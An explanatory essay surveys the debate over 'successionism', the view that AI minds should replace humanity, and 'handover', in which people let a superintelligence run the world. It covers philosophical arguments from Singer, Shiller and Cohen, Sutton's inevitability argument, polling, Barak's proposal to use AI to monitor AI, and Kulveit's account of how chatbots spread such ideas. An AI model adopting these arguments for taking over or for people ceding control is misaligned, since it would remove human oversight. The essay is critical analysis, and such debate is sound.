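In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for wanting to keep digital minds from taking over. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue at a party, wrote that Page saw digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page has not published the argument, so the case for it has to come from other sources.

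The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the term "speciesism" in 1975. He argued that suffering matters equally regardless of the sufferer's species, just as it does regardless of race or sex. If a machine can suffer, it is hard to see why its suffering should count for less because it is made of silicon. Such a machine would have a moral claim not to be tortured for fun.

But the principle of giving similar interests equal weight also protects people, who have an interest in staying alive and running their own affairs. A country can end discrimination against immigrants without evicting its existing residents. Singer also asked why greater intelligence should entitle humans to exploit animals when it does not entitle one human to exploit another. The same question applies to a machine that is cleverer than people.

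Successionists can still draw some support from Singer's principle. He thinks that killing is worse when the victim has more to lose, such as long-term plans. If a machine's life were far richer than any person's, someone who could rescue only one of them from a fire might have to choose the machine. Succession differs from this case because nothing yet forces anyone to choose between humans and machines.

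The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans more directly in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who get to know humanity thoroughly and conclude that the universe would be better without it. Williams thought it would be fair to ask a human who agreed to help them, "Which side are you on?" Many people share his reaction, but a racist could ask the same question of someone who protected members of another race. Loyalty to humans is safer when it supplements equal consideration than when it replaces it.

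### Better minds and more value

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave the most careful argument for succession in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts from the principle that people have a strong moral reason to give later generations a much better world if doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice. Engineers may one day be able to choose the traits of artificial beings, and could then give them much better lives than humans have. Shiller argues that humanity should in that case arrange its own extinction and leave the planet's resources to those beings. The argument works best if people stop having children, because killing everyone would be a great sacrifice.

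People might not have to die out for the better lives to exist. Machines could leave Earth its tiny share of sunlight and still use almost everything else the Sun gives off, which could support nearly all of those lives.

This will not satisfy someone who wants the largest possible total value. If each machine mind ran on 1,000 watts, the sunlight that Earth absorbs could support 120 trillion of them, or 15,000 for every person now alive. Whether to keep humanity then depends on whether we should add up value in this way.

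Many philosophers think that a being who is never created loses nothing. In 1973 Jan Narveson wrote that people are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, a machine that nobody builds has no claim to set against that of a person who would lose her life to make room for it.

That reply is decisive against killing people, but weaker against Shiller's version, in which everyone alive lives out a natural life. If future people have no claim to exist, that includes future humans. The remaining objection is the loss to people alive now. Many want children, and many care about what will happen to their language, town or religion after they die. If those losses are large, the proposal does not meet Shiller's condition that the loss be small.

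The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave another reason to resist the exchange. He argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. For example, a museum would be wrong to burn a Vermeer to get two slightly finer paintings. Cohen did not say that existing things must always be kept, so his argument would have less force if the successors were vastly better.

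Faggella describes consciousness as a flame and humanity as the torch that carries it for now. He asks why we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could carry it further. Samuel replies in Vox that nothing has value from a cosmic vantage point, because value is always value to someone, and people are valuable to themselves. Philosophers disagree about her claim about value. A simpler objection to the metaphor is that people, unlike torches, care about being discarded.

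### Whether the successors would feel anything

Shiller's and Faggella's arguments both depend on the machines being conscious. If the machines felt nothing, the result would be the society Bostrom described, rich but with nobody to benefit. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that scientific theories associate with consciousness and checked existing AI systems for them. They thought no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. They also assumed that the right computation would be enough for consciousness, which Penrose denies.

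Uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious does not by itself rule out replacing people with them. Suppose a machine life is worth ten times as much as a human life if machines are conscious and nothing if they are not, and there is a 20% chance that they are conscious. If keeping people has a value of 1, replacing them has an expected value of 0.2 × 10, or 2. But waiting until the answer was known would be better, because humanity could then replace itself only if machines were conscious. The expected value would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8.

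Waiting would also lose very little by the successionists' own standards. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, lowering the risk of losing the whole future by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Anyone who wants to fill the universe with happy machines should therefore be willing to wait until we know whether machines can be happy.

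In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the essayist Scott Alexander lists what would make him more willing to accept AIs as successors. They would have to be conscious, which he thinks deep learning may not guarantee. He would prefer many distinct individuals, since millions of copies of one model might be more like a hive mind than a nation. He also wants them to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics because that would help it make them, but it might never write a song.

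These conditions require more than intelligence, and competition would not necessarily produce any of them. Developers could check, at least roughly, whether machines were distinct individuals and whether they made art. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so a company that claimed today to have built a worthy successor could not show that the claim was true.

### Whether succession is inevitable

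Sutton's best-known argument is about what will happen, whatever anyone wants. In a podcast interview in September 2025 he set it out in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

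He concluded that power will pass to AI or to AI-enhanced people, which leaves open which kind of succession will occur. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai, he had urged people to embrace succession and prepare for it instead of resisting.

The first step is true but proves less than it seems to, because countries without a common government have still held back some technologies. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and 30 years later no one is confirmed to have cloned a person. Human cloning would never have made as much money as AI, though, so this is a modest precedent. The second and third steps look much stronger than they did when Sutton first made the argument. The fourth is plausible if the gap in intelligence is enormous, but among humans the cleverest seldom run countries.

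Even if all four steps hold, they do not show that succession would be good. A town below a failing dam should prepare for the flood without welcoming it. People also know they will die eventually, but they still try hard not to die this year. Similarly, expecting machines to take over at some point in the next thousand years is not a reason to let them do so in the next ten.

Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also help bring it about. If each company builds it because it is sure that another will, all of them will build it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of promoting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep everyone safe. This accusation does not refute Sutton, who is a university professor and gives his reasons, but it is a reason to ask who gains when the public believes that nothing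 can be done.

Elon Musk's posts have moved from warning toward acceptance. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. By April 2025 he thought humanity increasingly appeared to be one. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he suggested that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could count as success for a bootloader species, though he still warned of the risks.

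In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis finds something to admire in this role. She writes that people often act as bootloaders for other people, and gives the example of the immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island. But those immigrants chose to go, partly for the sake of children who would live with them.

### How common these views are

Successionism seems rare even in San Francisco. Teslo, who had moved there three weeks earlier, reports in *Handing over humanity* (2026) overhearing people say that humanity could acceptably disappear if something better replaced it, but says the view does not seem common. Samuel calls it highly influential. Both could be right, because a few people in the right jobs can have a lot of influence, but neither writer counted how many people hold the view.

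There is better polling of the public, though it concerns control more than extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October 2026 that about eight in ten American adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control.

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as successes. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, gives the results:

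| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| See an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would press a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |

Most respondents had probably never thought about some of these questions, and opinions about an imaginary world can change once people see the real one. Majority opinion also doesn't settle whether machines deserve rights, since majorities have been wrong about who deserves rights before. But whether people should give up control of their own lives depends in large part on what they want.

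### Handing over control by choice

By late 2026 the livelier debate was about a milder proposal called handover, in which people would survive in comfort but let a benevolent AI direct the future. This would still be succession, even though people would have chosen to give up power. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

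Alexander has described several versions of handover. Teslo reads him as favouring the most complete one, in which people first become confident that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". This is attractive because such an AI could end the competition that Bostrom feared and might govern better than any politician. People need not feel diminished by relying on it, just as a patient need not feel diminished by trusting a good doctor with his life.

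But a patient can change doctors, whereas once a superintelligence ran the police, the power stations and the armies, people could take back control only if it let them. They would therefore have to get its goals right the first time, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn. Teslo also asks when most of humanity would have agreed to this, and what democracy would mean afterwards. A referendum could answer the first question, but people born later could never reverse the result.

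In *Being Against Handoverism*, a survey of the debate from 4 December, Mowshowitz (2026) finds plenty of people who reject handover but hardly anyone with another plan. The policy writer Dean Ball had called handover a "silent consensus", and the alignment researcher Jan Leike disowned it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. For this to work, aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones, and the misaligned ones would have to stay too weak to endanger the world. It would also require a limit on the pace of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that avoids both handover and anything at least as bad.

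On 25 November, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were attacking the view, which it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz thought the wording was uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI agent write code already lets it make some decisions. Amodei denied supporting handover, and Mowshowitz thought the denial matched Amodei's earlier public statements. Connor Williams (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that people could reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic had been more explicit.

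Williams also cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but it comes from one newcomer, Teslo, and not from a survey. Amodei's private beliefs matter less than whether his company, or any of its rivals, could keep control of a superintelligence if it wanted to. A company that opposes handover but cannot prevent it will get the same result as one that favours it, and will have done less to choose which AI takes over.

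### Why the belief spreads

Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, has proposed an explanation for the spread of successionism that doesn't assume its arguments persuade people. He argues that an idea can spread by relieving an uncomfortable mental conflict. Someone who builds AI may believe that it could end humanity and also want to think of himself as a good person. Successionism lets him do both. In that view, he is a hero on the right side of history, and the future turns out well even if nobody he knows is in it.

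Kulveit adds that AI systems may help spread gentler versions of these ideas. Users may become attached to a chatbot that talks about its own consciousness or about a partnership between humans and machines. They then share the conversations, and later models may learn from them, as models did from writing about Sydney.

The explanation is plausible, but it could be true of every successionist without refuting any of their arguments. A man who believes his house is safe because he cannot bear to move may still be right. Critics also pointed out that the beliefs of Kulveit's side can be explained in the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy believing in AI catastrophe because it makes them feel they hold an important secret.

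Kulveit answers that questions about ultimate value are so hard that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, so people tend to settle on whatever suits them. He adds that hardly any philosophers defend the popular forms of successionism. But Shiller has defended replacement, and he deserves an answer about population ethics whatever his motives. Kulveit's account is more useful as a warning to people paid to build AI, who have good reason to recheck any argument that humanity's replacement would be fine and that their work is therefore fine too.
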